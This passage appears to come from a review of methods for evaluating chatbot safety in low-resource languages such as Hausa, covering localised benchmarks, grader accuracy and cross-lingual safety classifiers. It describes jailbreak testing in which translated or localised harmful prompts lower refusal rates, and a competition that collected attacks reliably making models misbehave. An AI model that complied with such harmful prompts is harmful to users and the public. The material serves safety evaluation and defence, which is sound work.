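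A language model then estimates the quality of that version. It lists the errors and rates each as critical if it makes the text incomprehensible, major if it disrupts the text, or minor. It also gives a mark from 0 to 1 for how well the prompt would work as a safety test in Malay. If accuracy conflicts with usefulness as a test, the model's instructions are to put usefulness first. The mention of the Lakers could therefore count as a defect even though the translation is correct.

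If the mark is below a threshold, a model receives the list of defects and refines the prompt. The rules require the model to adapt names, addresses, telephone formats and dates, convert money to a local sum of similar value, and replace idioms with local equivalents. The Lakers might become a Malaysian football club and the price a few hundred ringgit. Some details must stay the same. For example, a prompt that tests for bias against women must still be about women, and one that tests for bias against a nationality must keep that nationality.

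Human annotators then review all the output, including versions that the model judged accurate. A second person checks at least 10% of the entries. Safety experts and cultural consultants look at a random 5% and at any entry where the reviewer's confidence was 3 or lower out of 5.

Ning and colleagues inspected random samples of 500 entries to see how well this worked. Plain translation by a language model had errors in 71% of the Bengali entries and 36% of the Malay ones. After the full process, the figures were 12% and 3%. The errors probably include awkward localisation as well as lost meaning, so these rates are not values of *e* in the formula above. It is unclear whether Ning and colleagues measured the lower rates before or after the human corrections. If the models achieved most of the improvement alone, an evaluator could spend less on editors.

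The rules also make comparison with English harder. Reviewers may make a prompt more harmful but must never make it less so. This prevents them from softening the test, but if they often make prompts more harmful, the Bengali prompts will be harsher than the English ones, and part of any difference in the chatbot's answers between the two languages will come from the prompts.

For the native part, the team collected text from forums, social media and existing web datasets, with help from native speakers. They used two safety classifiers to select the harmful material and then removed near-duplicates. If a classifier doesn't recognise a local slur, the filter may discard the very text that native collection is meant to find. Forum text is also often an insult or a remark rather than a question someone would ask a chatbot.

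Ning and colleagues report LinguaSafe scores by language and type of harm, but not separately for native and translated items. They cite a 2024 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that translated data draws significantly less toxic output from models than naturally occurring text does. GPT-4o had a vulnerability score of 15.6 in English and 30.5 in Hungarian, where higher is worse. Without separate scores for native and translated items, a reader can't tell how much of that gap comes from the language and how much from different prompts.

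### Whether local prompts change the results

Akinode and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison. They took 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a widely used English benchmark, and prepared two versions in each African language. One is a faithful translation that keeps the Western setting. For the other, native speakers first moved the prompt to an African setting, for example by replacing a general question about exams with one about cheating in Uganda's national exams. (LoDNA, described in the previous section, similarly pairs literal and localised prompts.) The chatbots refused the adapted prompts least often.

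Part of this effect may come from added detail rather than culture. The adapted prompts are usually more detailed than the originals, as the researchers acknowledge, and a longer, more specific request may get a different answer in any setting. A lower refusal rate also doesn't always mean more unsafe answers. Akinode and colleagues separated three outcomes: the chatbot refuses, it complies with the harmful request, or it "deflects", which usually means that it misunderstood and answered something else. GPT-3.5 refused 56.3% of prompts in English and 17.8% in the African languages. Its rate of harmful compliance hardly changed, from 39.9% to 38.1%, because deflections rose from 3.8% to 44.1%. With GPT-4o, refusals fell by 18 percentage points and harmful compliance rose by 7. An evaluator who wants an unsafe-response rate should compare prompt sets by harmful compliance and treat refusal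 figures with caution.

Tasawong and colleagues tested graders instead of chatbots, with three kinds of prompt that help to show what makes local material difficult:

- They took 600 items from three English benchmarks, ran them through Google Translate and had speakers edit every translation.
- They asked speakers to choose topics from their own cultures, 1,338 in all, and to write a safe and a harmful prompt about each in English and in their own language.
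- They listed 120 things that people should not do in each country and used templates to turn them into requests, such as a request for an article encouraging the behaviour. Four annotators then judged each item, since breaking a custom is not always harmful. In the guidelines, a request for an article urging everyone to write with their left hand counts as safe.

The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. The area measures how well a grader ranks harmful prompts above safe ones. A perfect grader scores 100, and one that ranks prompts at random scores roughly the percentage of harmful prompts in the set.

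| | Taken from English benchmarks | Written by speakers | Based on local taboos |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, English** | 94.9 | 98.9 | 65.2 |
| **GPT-4o, Southeast Asian languages** | 92.3 | 98.1 | 59.7 |
| **Llama Guard 3 (8B), English** | 93.9 | 97.3 | 56.7 |
| **Llama Guard 3 (8B), Southeast Asian languages** | 90.4 | 95.7 | 47.4 |
| **Random ranking** | 58 | 50 | about 22 |

Prompts written by speakers of the target language were no harder for graders than imported ones. If someone asks how to set off a bomb at a festival, a grader can recognise the harm without knowing the festival. Prompts about taboos were much harder, even in English. Averaged over all the graders, scores were between 5 and 6 points lower in a Southeast Asian language than in English for each kind of prompt, but about 36 points lower on taboos than on imported prompts, whether in English or a Southeast Asian language.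 A grader that reads Thai perfectly could therefore still fail on prompts about Thai taboos.

The 36-point fall exaggerates the difficulty, however. Annotators labelled fewer of the taboo prompts harmful, so the score for random ranking also falls by about 36 points. Tasawong and colleagues also had the graders judge *responses*, where the harmful share is similar in the two sets (42% and about 38%), and the average score still fell by 21 points. That is better evidence of a real difficulty, but about 85% of the "harmful" responses in the taboo set are ones labelled "sensitive" because the annotators could not agree, which the researchers counted as harmful. Thai annotators, for instance, disagreed about criticism of the royal family. Some of the graders' mistakes may therefore be on items that reasonable people from the same country would also disagree about.

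A general instruction to consider the country's norms did little to help. Scores on taboo prompts in the local languages rose by 7.3 points for SEA-LION, a model trained extensively on Southeast Asian text, but fell slightly for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

### What happens when the grader has the local rules

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) gave graders explicit local rules. It started from some of the English questions collected by the Google-led Amplify Initiative. The full collection has 8,091 questions in seven languages, written by 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, including health workers, teachers, religious leaders and lawyers.

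The experts' questions supply UbuntuGuard's local knowledge, and language models wrote most of the rest. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for a chatbot. For a question about whether to become a pastor because pastors are said to be rich, the first rule is that the chatbot must not present the job in Nigeria as a path to quick wealth. Two other models wrote a short dialogue in which the chatbot follows the rules and another in which it breaks at least one. Google Translate then put the rules and dialogues into the African languages, including Hausa.

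Abdullahi and colleagues used an automatic quality score to remove bad translations. Four volunteers, one each for Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa, read 20 items apiece to help set the cut-off at 70%. The filter reduced 3,572 test items to 2,307. Hausa went from 468 to 278 and Igbo from 388 to 98, while Swahili lost none and Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, lost all its items. The Hausa losses came mainly from the rules, which scored 66% on average against 93% for the dialogues. The filter may also have removed some local expressions, if the software translated those worst.

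The quality score may be unreliable in languages that nobody checked. Ewe, spoken in Ghana and Togo, scored over 95% for both rules and dialogues, but the graders made more mistakes in Ewe than in any other language when the rules were in English. Abdullahi and colleagues attribute this to a lack of Ewe in the graders' training. But a GPT model produces the quality score, and if that model is weak in Ewe, it might give poor translations high scores.

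When the rules and dialogues were both in English, all seven general language models reached an F1 of at least 94 out of 100. African subject matter was evidently not much of an obstacle when the grader was given the rules, though the task may also have been easy because language models wrote the violations. Llama Guard 3, which applies its own fixed categories of harm, scored only 50, but CultureGuard, which also has fixed categories, scored 87.

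The graders' scores fell when only the dialogues were in African languages, with DeepSeek-3.1 dropping from 98.4 to 83.1 and Llama-3.3-70B from 98.5 to 87.6. When the rules were in African languages too, the scores of these two graders fell further, to 80.6 and 76.5. Eleven of the 15 graders did better with English rules than with translated ones, so an evaluator may not need to translate her policy into Hausa for the grader.

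*The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* (Olofsson, 2026) takes UbuntuGuard as evidence that safety categories rooted in Western contexts miss harms specific to African cultures. That may be true, but the comparison between languages can't establish it, because the items have the same African content in every language version. The fall in scores shows the effect of the language and any translation errors.

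UbuntuGuard and SEA-SafeguardBench differ in too many ways to compare strictly, but their results suggest that the evaluator should ask Hausa speakers which local practices are dangerous or deeply offensive, and write the answers into her policy. A grader can apply a written rule that it would not have inferred itself, and the speakers can settle disputed cases before they start labelling.

### Collecting prompts from many people, or from a model

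A competition is a quick way to collect many locally written prompts. GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, and the data-science platform Zindi ran one in March and April 2026. Participants had to find prompts that made language models misbehave in African languages. The competition produced the African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark, published on 29 July 2026.

meganomaly (2026), in *Final Scores Are Live 🙌 Congrats to the winners!*, explains on Zindi's behalf how the organisers reduced 42,329 submissions from 320 participants to 4,216 tests. They removed entries with missing information or unsupported languages, and then thousands of copies and near-copies. Several language models scored the rest on whether the attack was valid, whether the target had really failed, whether the participant had classified the attack correctly, and whether it was more than trivial or culturally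 specific. Finally, the organisers ran the attacks again and kept only those that reliably produced the unsafe behaviour.

Hausa makes up 21.6% of the tests, or about 900 prompts, according to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*. Zindi advertised five prizes worth $5,000 in total, or about $1.20 for each test in the benchmark. That figure excludes the organisers' work and computing, and most participants won no money.

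tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* points out that the organisers published the tests without failure rates for any system. An evaluator who runs the tests can't treat the result as an ordinary unsafe-response rate, because the set contains only attacks that have already worked on some model. That model would fail nearly all of them. Other chatbots may do better, but the prompts are much more likely to draw unsafe responses than a random sample of what people type.

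TukaBench has a milder form of the same problem. Data collectors in Nigeria wrote 343 of its prompts, and the researchers removed any that GPT-5.2 easily refused. Prompt sets like these are good for finding weaknesses and for comparing chatbots that weren't used to select the prompts, but they give poor estimates of how often a chatbot fails in normal use.

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) avoided that selection in *AfriGuard* by having a model propose the local content. For ten African languages, including Hausa, they gave Grok 3 a country and a type of harm and asked for realistic scenarios. They chose Grok partly because safety training sometimes stopped other models from writing about sensitive subjects. Three people from each country rated every scenario for plausibility and cultural authenticity. Grok then wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario. Three native speakers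 labelled the prompts, and reviewers corrected Google Translate's translations of them. The Hausa test set has 996 prompts based on 249 scenarios.

This is a cheap way to get varied prompts with a local setting, each with an English version. Its weakness is that reviewers have no obvious way to add a scam or taboo absent from Grok's training data, though they can reject scenarios that seem unrealistic. Evaluators using this method could also ask the reviewers to write down anything they think is missing.

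### Combining translated and local prompts

There is a good argument for keeping translated prompts, because they allow a comparison between languages item by item. Suppose the evaluator puts the same 200 questions to a chatbot in English and Hausa. Eight get unsafe answers in both languages, 2 only in English and 22 only in Hausa. The rates are 5% and 15%, and the difference is

(22 − 2) / 200 = 10 percentage points

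with a margin of error of about 4.6 points at the usual 95% confidence. With two unrelated sets of 200 prompts, the margin would be about 5.8 points, and she would need around 320 prompts in each language to match the precision of the pairs. More importantly, if the Hausa prompts were unrelated to the English ones, the 10 points might only mean that the Hausa writers had asked for worse things. She can also read the 22 pairs and look for mistranslations or a shared subject.

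This argument supports pairing, whichever direction the translation goes. Someone can translate a Hausa speaker's prompt into English, or the speaker can write it in both languages, as Tasawong and colleagues asked their speakers to do. Some slang will be lost, but with both versions the evaluator can tell whether the chatbot fails because of the language or the subject. Translated English prompts still have an advantage when there are many languages. One set of 200 prompts works for twenty languages, whereas local prompts from each language would need translating into all the others.

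A mixed set can meet both needs. Suppose the evaluator uses 300 corrected translations from an English benchmark and 300 prompts by Hausa speakers, runs both in both languages, and gets these unsafe-response rates:

| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| **From an English benchmark** | 4% | 9% |
| **From Hausa speakers** | 10% | 17% |

The top row can be compared with results for other languages tested on the same prompts. The right-hand column shows that the imported prompts alone would have understated the problem. The chatbot also does worse on the local prompts in English, so improving its Hausa wouldn't be enough to fix the problem.

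She should be careful about combining the two Hausa rates. If half of real harmful requests resemble the imported prompts, the overall rate is 13%, but if only a fifth do, it is 15.4%. Usually nobody knows the right proportion, so it is better to report both rates and say where the prompts came from.

TukaBench includes translated, adapted and locally written prompts for each language, as well as versions that mix the language with English, as many bilingual speakers do. It also includes 100 harmless translated prompts, a practice worth copying. If a chatbot refuses ordinary Hausa questions or gives irrelevant answers, the evaluator has reason to suspect that some of its safe answers to harmful prompts come from poor comprehension.

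## Training a safety classifier without target-language labels

Once the chatbot has answered the Hausa prompts, the evaluator needs a grader for the answers. Suppose she has tens of thousands of English examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and none in Hausa. She can use the English examples to get a Hausa safety classifier in three ways, which differ in what she translates.

In zero-shot transfer, she fine-tunes a multilingual encoder such as XLM-R on the English labels, then uses it to classify Hausa answers directly. This saves the expense of translation and avoids translation errors, but the classifier's accuracy on Hausa depends heavily on how well the encoder's Hausa and English vectors match.

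In translate-train, the developer machine-translates the English examples into Hausa, keeps their labels, and fine-tunes the classifier on the Hausa text. The translation only has to be done once. Scattered errors do limited damage because thousands of other examples outweigh them. Systematic errors are worse because they repeat across the training data. For example, if the software always translates a slang term for a drug literally, the classifier never trains on the word that Hausa speakers use.

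In translate-test, she leaves the training data in English and translates each Hausa answer into English before grading it. She can use the best English classifier available without training anything, and translation software usually writes better English than Hausa. However, a bad translation can spoil the verdict on that answer. Suppose the English classifier catches 85% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and the translation hides the danger in one unsafe answer out of ten, perhaps by giving a poisonous plant the name of a harmless one. The sensitivity is then

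0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.775

so a classifier that reads Hausa directly would need to catch more than 77.5% of unsafe answers to beat it on this measure.

### When translating first wins

In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) compared translate-test with direct classification for detecting toxicity (abusive or hateful language). They used ten datasets covering 17 languages, all containing text written and labelled by people. They tested eight open classifiers and five translation systems, including GPT-4o and NLLB, a model built for translation.

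For 16 of the languages, there was a classifier that could process the language but was trained on a different kind of text. In 13 of these, translating into English first gave a higher AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks toxic texts above harmless ones. The gain was large in Ukrainian, from 0.64 to 0.85, and in Turkish, from 0.75 to 0.96.

Four of translation's 13 wins are very weak evidence. In Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, both methods scored below 0.5, and random guessing would score about 0.5. Both also scored below 0.5 in Hebrew and Hindi, so the datasets for these six languages may be poorly matched to the classifiers. Translation wins in 9 of the other 10 languages. The exception is Arabic, where the best direct classifier was trained partly on Arabic examples.

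This is good evidence for translation, but only for languages with plenty of text. All nine languages have at least 35 million documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web pages. The study's one other language with a believable score is Amharic, which has about 280,000. Translation reached 0.99 on Amharic, against 0.88 for a classifier trained on the same Amharic dataset. The 0.99 is the highest score in the comparison, and it came from a small general model translating a low-resource language, so it would be wise to wait for a replication.

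A classifier trained on labels from the same dataset is harder to beat. In the seven languages with such a classifier, translation won in Amharic, German and Turkish, tied in French and Italian, and lost in Spanish and Russian. Bell and colleagues also picked the best combination for each language after seeing the scores, which favours translation because it offers more combinations. But when they fixed the classifier and chose only the translation system, translation still won in 12 of 16 languages.

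Translation helped more in languages with more text and better translation quality. It therefore tends to help least in the languages with the fewest labels.

The translation model may also refuse to translate harmful text. Llama 3.1 8B refused some of the toxic texts, most often in Thai. Fine-tuning it on translation examples lowered the refusal rate in every language, and annotators who checked a sample of the texts it had refused found that the fine-tuned model had translated every text in the sample. As with prompts, the refused answers may well be the most harmful, so dropping them would probably make the reported rate of harmful answers too low.

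These results may not apply to a chatbot's answers. Tweets often contain slurs, jokes and deliberate misspellings, which translate badly. Chatbots mostly write standard prose, and any danger usually lies in the content rather than the tone, so translation may preserve it better. The study also doesn't test translate-train, since none of its classifiers were trained on translated text.

### How CREST covers a hundred languages from thirteen

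In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) combine translate-train with zero-shot transfer. They train a classifier on translated data in 13 languages and rely on transfer for the rest of the 100 languages that XLM-R covers. To choose the 13, they first measured how close XLM-R places the languages to each other.

They translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100 languages and ran every translation through XLM-R, which produces a vector for each token (a word or fragment of a word). For a prompt with *L* tokens they took the average:

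*e* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*_L) / *L*

Averaging *e* over all the prompts in each language gave 100 vectors, one per language. The k-means algorithm then divided these vectors into a chosen number of groups so that each vector was close to the centre of its group.

They chose eight groups, but their explanation can't be right as written. They say eight gave the maximal inertia, which is the sum of squared distances from each point to the centre of its group. But inertia is highest with only one group and normally falls with each group added.

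The groups only partly follow language families. The Romance languages are grouped together, as are most languages of India. Hausa is grouped with Swahili, Amharic, Somali, Oromo, Xhosa and Malagasy, which come from several families. Indonesian and Malay are in different groups even though their speakers can largely understand each other. The vectors may partly reflect how much text XLM-R was trained on in each language, or the translation systems, since different systems translated different languages.

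Bansal and Mishra took one to three high-resource languages from each group, including Swahili from Hausa's group. They translated Aegis 2.0, a dataset with about 30,000 human-labelled training samples in English, into the other 12 languages. They then fine-tuned two sizes of XLM-R, with 279 million and 560 million parameters, on all 13 versions to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Both models were trained only on users' prompts and the labels for those prompts. An evaluator who used CREST to grade a chatbot's *answers* would be using it for a task that its developers did not test.

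The tests used six English safety benchmarks, machine-translated into 11 low-resource languages that were not in the training data. The larger model's average F1 was 86.3 in English, 83.9 in Hausa and between 82.6 and 86.3 across the 11 languages. The smaller model scored 83.7 in English and 79.1 in Hausa.

### False alarms that the average hides

A loss of 2.4 points between English and Hausa looks like very successful transfer. But four of the six benchmarks contain only unsafe prompts. A classifier can't raise a false alarm on such a set, so its precision is always 1 and F1 depends only on recall *R*:

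F1 = 2*R* / (1 + *R*)

These four sets contain only unsafe prompts, so a classifier that called everything unsafe would score 100 on them. The table lists the larger model's results on these sets separately from those on the two sets that also contain safe prompts.

| | Safe prompts included | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HarmBench** | No | 86.9 | 88.6 |
| **StrongReject** | No | 96.4 | 91.3 |
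| **RedTeam2k** | No | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| **JBB-Judge** | No | 88.7 | 85.9 |
| **JBB-Behaviors** | Yes | 78.1 | 71.5 |
| **Aegis 2.0 test set** | Yes | 85.2 | 78.3 |

The English and Hausa averages are within half a point of each other on the four sets without safe prompts, but Hausa is almost 7 points lower on the two sets that include them. The larger model seems to catch unsafe prompts about as often in Hausa as in English, so the drop is probably because it wrongly flags more safe ones. False alarms can badly inflate the measured rate of unsafe responses when most answers are safe.

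The smaller model did worse, with an F1 of 66.4 in Hausa on JBB-Behaviors, which has 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on similar subjects. Labelling all 200 unsafe would give a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 66.7. A classifier that labelled two thirds of each group correctly would get the same F1, so an evaluator would need the smaller model's sensitivity and specificity in Hausa to know which of these it resembles. Bansal and Mishra have released only the smaller model, so she can't use the larger one instead.

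### Choosing the source languages

Bansal and Mishra also trained classifiers on single languages to see which ones transfer best, and tested three of these on 15 languages in the Indian group. Hindi, which has the most resources of the three, was the best source, with an average F1 of 85.6, compared with 84.8 for Kannada and 78.0 for Sindhi. The Sindhi training data may also have been worse, because translation software handles Sindhi less well.

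Their classifier trained on Hindi scored 83.91 on Assamese, compared with 84.65 for one trained on Assamese. On Sindhi, it scored 86.11, compared with 85.59 for one trained on Sindhi. Transfer seems to have replaced the target-language data almost completely.

However, the "direct" training did not use labels from Assamese or Sindhi speakers. Both sets of training data were machine translations of the same English examples, with the same English labels, so the comparison is between translate-train in Hindi and translate-train in Assamese. The test sets were also machine translations, and four of the six contained no safe prompts. The result suggests that an evaluator with only translated data may do as well training on a large related language as on the target language, but it doesn't show that transfer can replace native labels.

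In a second experiment, Bansal and Mishra trained one classifier on Hindi, one on Chinese and one on both, then tested each on six languages from the Indian group and six from the East and Southeast Asian group. On the Indian languages, the Hindi classifier averaged 86.3 and the Chinese one 82.7. On the East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese classifier averaged 85.8 and the Hindi one 85.1. Training on the language from the same group as the test languages was better each time, but training on both was best, averaging 87.6 on the Indian languages and 87.4 on the East and Southeast Asian ones.

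Separating the benchmarks again changes the picture:

| | Indian, unsafe prompts only | Indian, safe and unsafe | East and Southeast Asian, unsafe prompts only | East and Southeast Asian, safe and unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese** | 86.2 | 75.7 | 89.2 | 79.2 |
| **Hindi** | 91.0 | 76.8 | 88.4 | 78.3 |
| **Both** | 93.8 | 75.3 | 92.5 | 77.0 |

On the two tests that include safe prompts, the classifier trained on both languages had the lowest average of the three in both groups. It came second on the Aegis test but last on JBB-Behaviors, which pulled its average down. Its higher overall average may therefore come partly from flagging more prompts, whether safe or harmful. The advantage of a source language from the same group also shrinks to about one point on these two tests.

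These experiments support choosing a source language with plenty of text and good translation software, and weakly favour a related one. They don't show that the eight groups help, because Bansal and Mishra did not compare their 13 languages with 13 chosen at random, or with English alone. Hausa has no obvious best source. Swahili is in Hausa's CREST group but belongs to another language family, while Arabic is distantly related to Hausa and has given it many loanwords. An evaluator might therefore train on both and check which false alarms and misses remain in a small sample of real Hausa answers.

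### How classifiers do on text that people wrote

Bansal and Mishra tested CREST on two collections that they describe as native. One of them, IndicSafe, covers South Asian languages and includes harmless prompts. The larger model scored 81.8 on IndicSafe's original texts and 84.9 on their English versions. This 3-point gap is encouraging for transfer. It also fits Bell and colleagues' finding that translating into English first often helps, if machine translation is as good as these English versions.

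Both models did much worse on Cultural Kaleidoscope, which contains questions that are offensive or harmful in particular cultures. Bansal and Mishra labelled all the questions they used as harmful. The larger model scored 56.8, which by the formula above means it caught only about 40% of them. The smaller one caught about 53%.

They take this as a sign of what machine translation leaves out. That may be part of the explanation, but the questions appear to be in English, since they also ran WalledGuard, which supports only English, and it caught about 51%. If so, the failure isn't about transfer between languages, and the classifiers had probably never learned that these things were harmful. The graders that Tasawong and colleagues tested similarly missed Southeast Asian taboos even in English.

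Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tried to solve part of the problem in *PolyGuard* by including conversations from real users. Their starting point was also an English safety dataset, WildGuardMix, which they machine-translated into 16 other languages to make 1.47 million samples. They added 430,000 samples from public logs of people talking to chatbots. They then fine-tuned several language models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, to judge both prompts and answers.

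Models, rather than people, labelled most of this data for PolyGuard's list of harms. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o labelled the English samples, and a third model helped to settle disagreements. The translations kept those labels, and GPT-4o alone labelled the real conversations. People checked 50 items in each language. The translations preserved the harm in most cases, as the annotators' majority verdicts on the English text and its translation almost always matched, with an agreement score of 0.94 (Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same reference points as kappa). But individual annotators agreed only moderately about what counts as harmful, with a score of 0.46.

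Kumar and colleagues trained one version of their classifier on only the translations and another on only the real conversations. On their own translated benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.0 when trained on the translations and 64.7 when trained on the conversations. On a group of other multilingual benchmarks, both versions scored about 74.6, even though there were less than a third as many conversations as translations. Some of those benchmarks resemble the conversations, which helped the conversation-trained version. Still, the gap on the translated benchmark suggests that translated tests overstate how well a classifier trained on translations performs. All of CREST's results on the 11 low-resource languages come from translated tests.

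Including a language in the training data did not guarantee good results on text from its speakers. The same PolyGuard model, trained on both sources, caught 46% of toxic Thai tweets, although Thai is one of its 17 training languages. It caught 65% of toxic texts in Ukrainian, which is not one of the 17 but is close to three that are: Russian, Polish and Czech. The two datasets differ in more than language, so these rates aren't directly comparable. The Thai tweets also seem to be hard to classify by other methods, since Bell and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.67 on the same collection after translation.

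On the translated benchmark, PolyGuard's F1 was 87.1 for harmful prompts and 74.1 for harmful answers. Whether an answer is unsafe can depend on one wrong dose or a missing warning in several paragraphs of harmless text, while a harmful request is often obvious from its first line. A classifier's score on prompts is therefore a poor guide to how well it will grade answers, and an evaluator should look at the two scores separately.

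### Which languages are likely to cause trouble

An evaluator can check several properties of a language before she trains anything. None of them predicts failure reliably alone.

The most basic factor in transfer is how much text in the target language the encoder was trained on. Azime and colleagues list the amount in MADLAD, a large collection of web text, for their ten African languages. Swahili has 2,400 megabytes, Hausa 630, Yoruba 239, Twi 25 and Wolof 5. XLM-R's hundred pretraining languages don't include Yoruba, Igbo or Zulu, which have about 100 million speakers between them, so CREST doesn't claim to cover them.

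The CREST models did not always score higher in languages with more web text. The larger model scored 78.0 on the Icelandic version of the Aegis test set and 78.3 on the Hausa version, although Icelandic has far more web text. The smaller model had its lowest average in Thai, which has tens of millions of web documents.

Bansal and Mishra attribute the weak Icelandic results to how the encoder splits words. XLM-R has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, shared across all its languages. Common words in languages with a lot of training text get their own token, while the tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces. The Icelandic word *eiturlyfjasali*, "drug dealer", might become five or six fragments that mean little separately. The encoder has to derive the meaning from the combination, and its training data may have included too few examples for it to learn how.

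Splitting words into many tokens also makes texts longer for the encoder, which can read at most 512 tokens. Bansal and Mishra removed longer texts from their data, up to 3% in a few languages and more where words split into many pieces, so their scores leave out some of the texts that splitting would affect most. Chatbot answers are usually longer than prompts, so an answer that fits in English may be cut off in Hausa, perhaps before the dangerous instruction. The evaluator can check this without labels by counting the tokens in a hundred Hausa answers and in their English translations. If many answers exceed the limit, she can grade them in overlapping parts and call an answer unsafe if any part is, though this makes false alarms more likely.

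Rich morphology, where a word takes many forms, makes splitting worse. In Hausa, *littafi* is "book" and *littattafai* is "books", so the two may share few tokens. But morphology can't fully explain the Icelandic result. Slovenian nouns also have many endings, and the larger CREST model scored 84.4 on the Slovenian Aegis test, less than a point below English. Slovenian is closely related to Czech and Russian, which were in the training data, and that may have made up for its complex morphology.

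A shared script should help because names and loanwords then use the same tokens, but Bansal and Mishra's results support this only weakly. They report steadier results for some languages in the Latin alphabet. On the Aegis test, however, the larger model averaged 81.1 in the six low-resource languages with Latin script and 81.6 in the five without it. It also did better in Georgian, which has its own alphabet, than in Hausa, which uses Latin script.

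Differences in spelling within a language may matter more. Most Hausa writing today uses the Latin alphabet, but some uses Arabic script. People also often replace some of the standard Latin letters when typing, so *ƙarya* ("lie") may appear as *karya*, which can mean "break". A classifier trained on tidy translations has little chance to learn these variations. This is a bigger problem for grading prompts than for grading answers, since chatbots tend to use standard spelling.

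People who speak several languages also mix them within a sentence (code-switching). Kumar and colleagues found that PolyGuard's F1 fell from 94.1 on English prompts to 88.6 on versions that mix languages. On another dataset, it scored 87.9 in English, 85.1 on mixed text and 83.0 on full translations. Mixing lowered the score less than full translation did, probably because some English remained. Hausa with English phrases may therefore be easier to grade than pure Hausa, but Hausa mixed with another low-resource language could well be harder than either.

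### Newer classifiers and native speakers' verdicts

AfriGuard, published in October 2026, is a better test for the evaluator's purpose than the translated benchmarks because its labels come from native speakers. Half its prompts are safe, so false alarms lower the score. Azime and colleagues report weighted F1, which is close to macro F1 here. Random guessing would score about 50, and flagging every prompt would score about 33.

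They ran several families of safety classifiers on it, including Llama Guard, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and PolyGuard. Nearly half the classifiers scored 53.1 or less in the African languages, hardly better than chance. General language models mostly did better, so they are worth considering as graders. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss unsafe prompts, while the other classifiers tended to flag safe ones. If the classifiers made the same errors on answers, an evaluator could make the same chatbot look safer or more dangerous in Hausa by changing the classifier.

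The prompts should not have been hard to judge, since Grok was told to make the unsafe ones highly dangerous and the safe ones benign, and all three annotators agreed on about 99% of them. A classifier that fails here would probably do no better on borderline answers.

Azime and colleagues also trained their own classifier, starting from AfroXLMR, a version of XLM-R further pretrained on African languages. This extra pretraining uses only unlabelled text, so it can help with languages that XLM-R handles poorly. They fine-tuned the model on AfriGuard's training data in English and the ten languages, along with English prompts about other African countries. The 270-million-parameter classifier was competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, which is more than thirty times as large, but it still did better in English than in the African languages.

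AfroXLMR's training and test prompts came from the same language model and templates, which must have helped it, even though the test scenarios were new. The training data also included native speakers' labels and corrections, so the result doesn't show how well AfroXLMR would perform with translated English labels alone. Testing this would be useful and take little extra work for an evaluator who already has a translated dataset.

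*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by Astroware AI, describes a way to reduce false alarms in translate-train. Its developers generated training prompts from a detailed written policy. For each type of harmful request, they also generated a harmless one with the same subject and similar vocabulary. They spread both kinds across 46 languages so that a prompt's language doesn't indicate whether it is harmful. If most of the Hausa examples in a training set were attacks, a classifier could learn to treat Hausa as a sign of danger. The company's headline F1 of 90.9 for its smaller model is an average over seven general benchmarks, and doesn't show how well the method works in any one low-resource language. So far, HaloGuard classifies only prompts.

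For Hausa, the evaluator could reasonably start with translate-test, using a classifier trained to judge answers, because it needs no further training and translation software handles Hausa passably. She could then train AfroXLMR on translated question-and-answer pairs, half of them safe and half unsafe, and run both classifiers on the same chatbot answers. If they often disagree, at least one is unreliable, and a fluent speaker can find out why by reading some of the disputed answers. Agreement doesn't prove that they are accurate, because both learned from English labels and may miss the same local harms. For Wolof, with 5 megabytes of web text, the encoder and the translation system may both be too weak to make this comparison worthwhile, and it would probably be better to pay fluent readers to grade the answers directly.

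## Deciding how many target-language labels to buy

An evaluator who pays fluent speakers to label some of the chatbot's Hausa answers can use the labels to fine-tune the grader, which is few-shot transfer, or to check how often the grader is wrong. With a zero-shot classifier such as Bansal and Mishra's, she can use every label for checking. If she trains the grader on some labels, she needs others for the check, because the grader may do better on answers it was trained on.

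Suppose a speaker takes three minutes to read an answer and earns $18 an hour, the wage Tasawong and colleagues paid. With two readings per answer, 100 labels take ten hours and cost $180, plus a little for third readings. To set a budget, the evaluator needs to know what the next 100 labels would add.

### What the first few hundred labels add

The most detailed evidence comes from hate speech detection. Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, started with XLM-T, a version of XLM-R further pretrained on 198 million tweets. They fine-tuned it on 20,000 English examples that people had labelled as hateful or not, and then on between 10 and 2,000 labelled tweets in Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic or Italian. For comparison, they trained XLM-T without the English stage. Results from small samples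 depend heavily on which tweets they contain, so the researchers averaged scores over ten random samples of each size.

The table gives macro F1 on other tweets from the same target-language dataset. The English examples here come from a collection that people wrote to be hard for hate-speech classifiers.

| | 20 labels, no English | 20 labels, English first | 200 labels, no English | 200 labels, English first | 2,000 labels, no English | 2,000 labels, English first |
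|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| **Portuguese** | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| **Hindi** | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| **Arabic** | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
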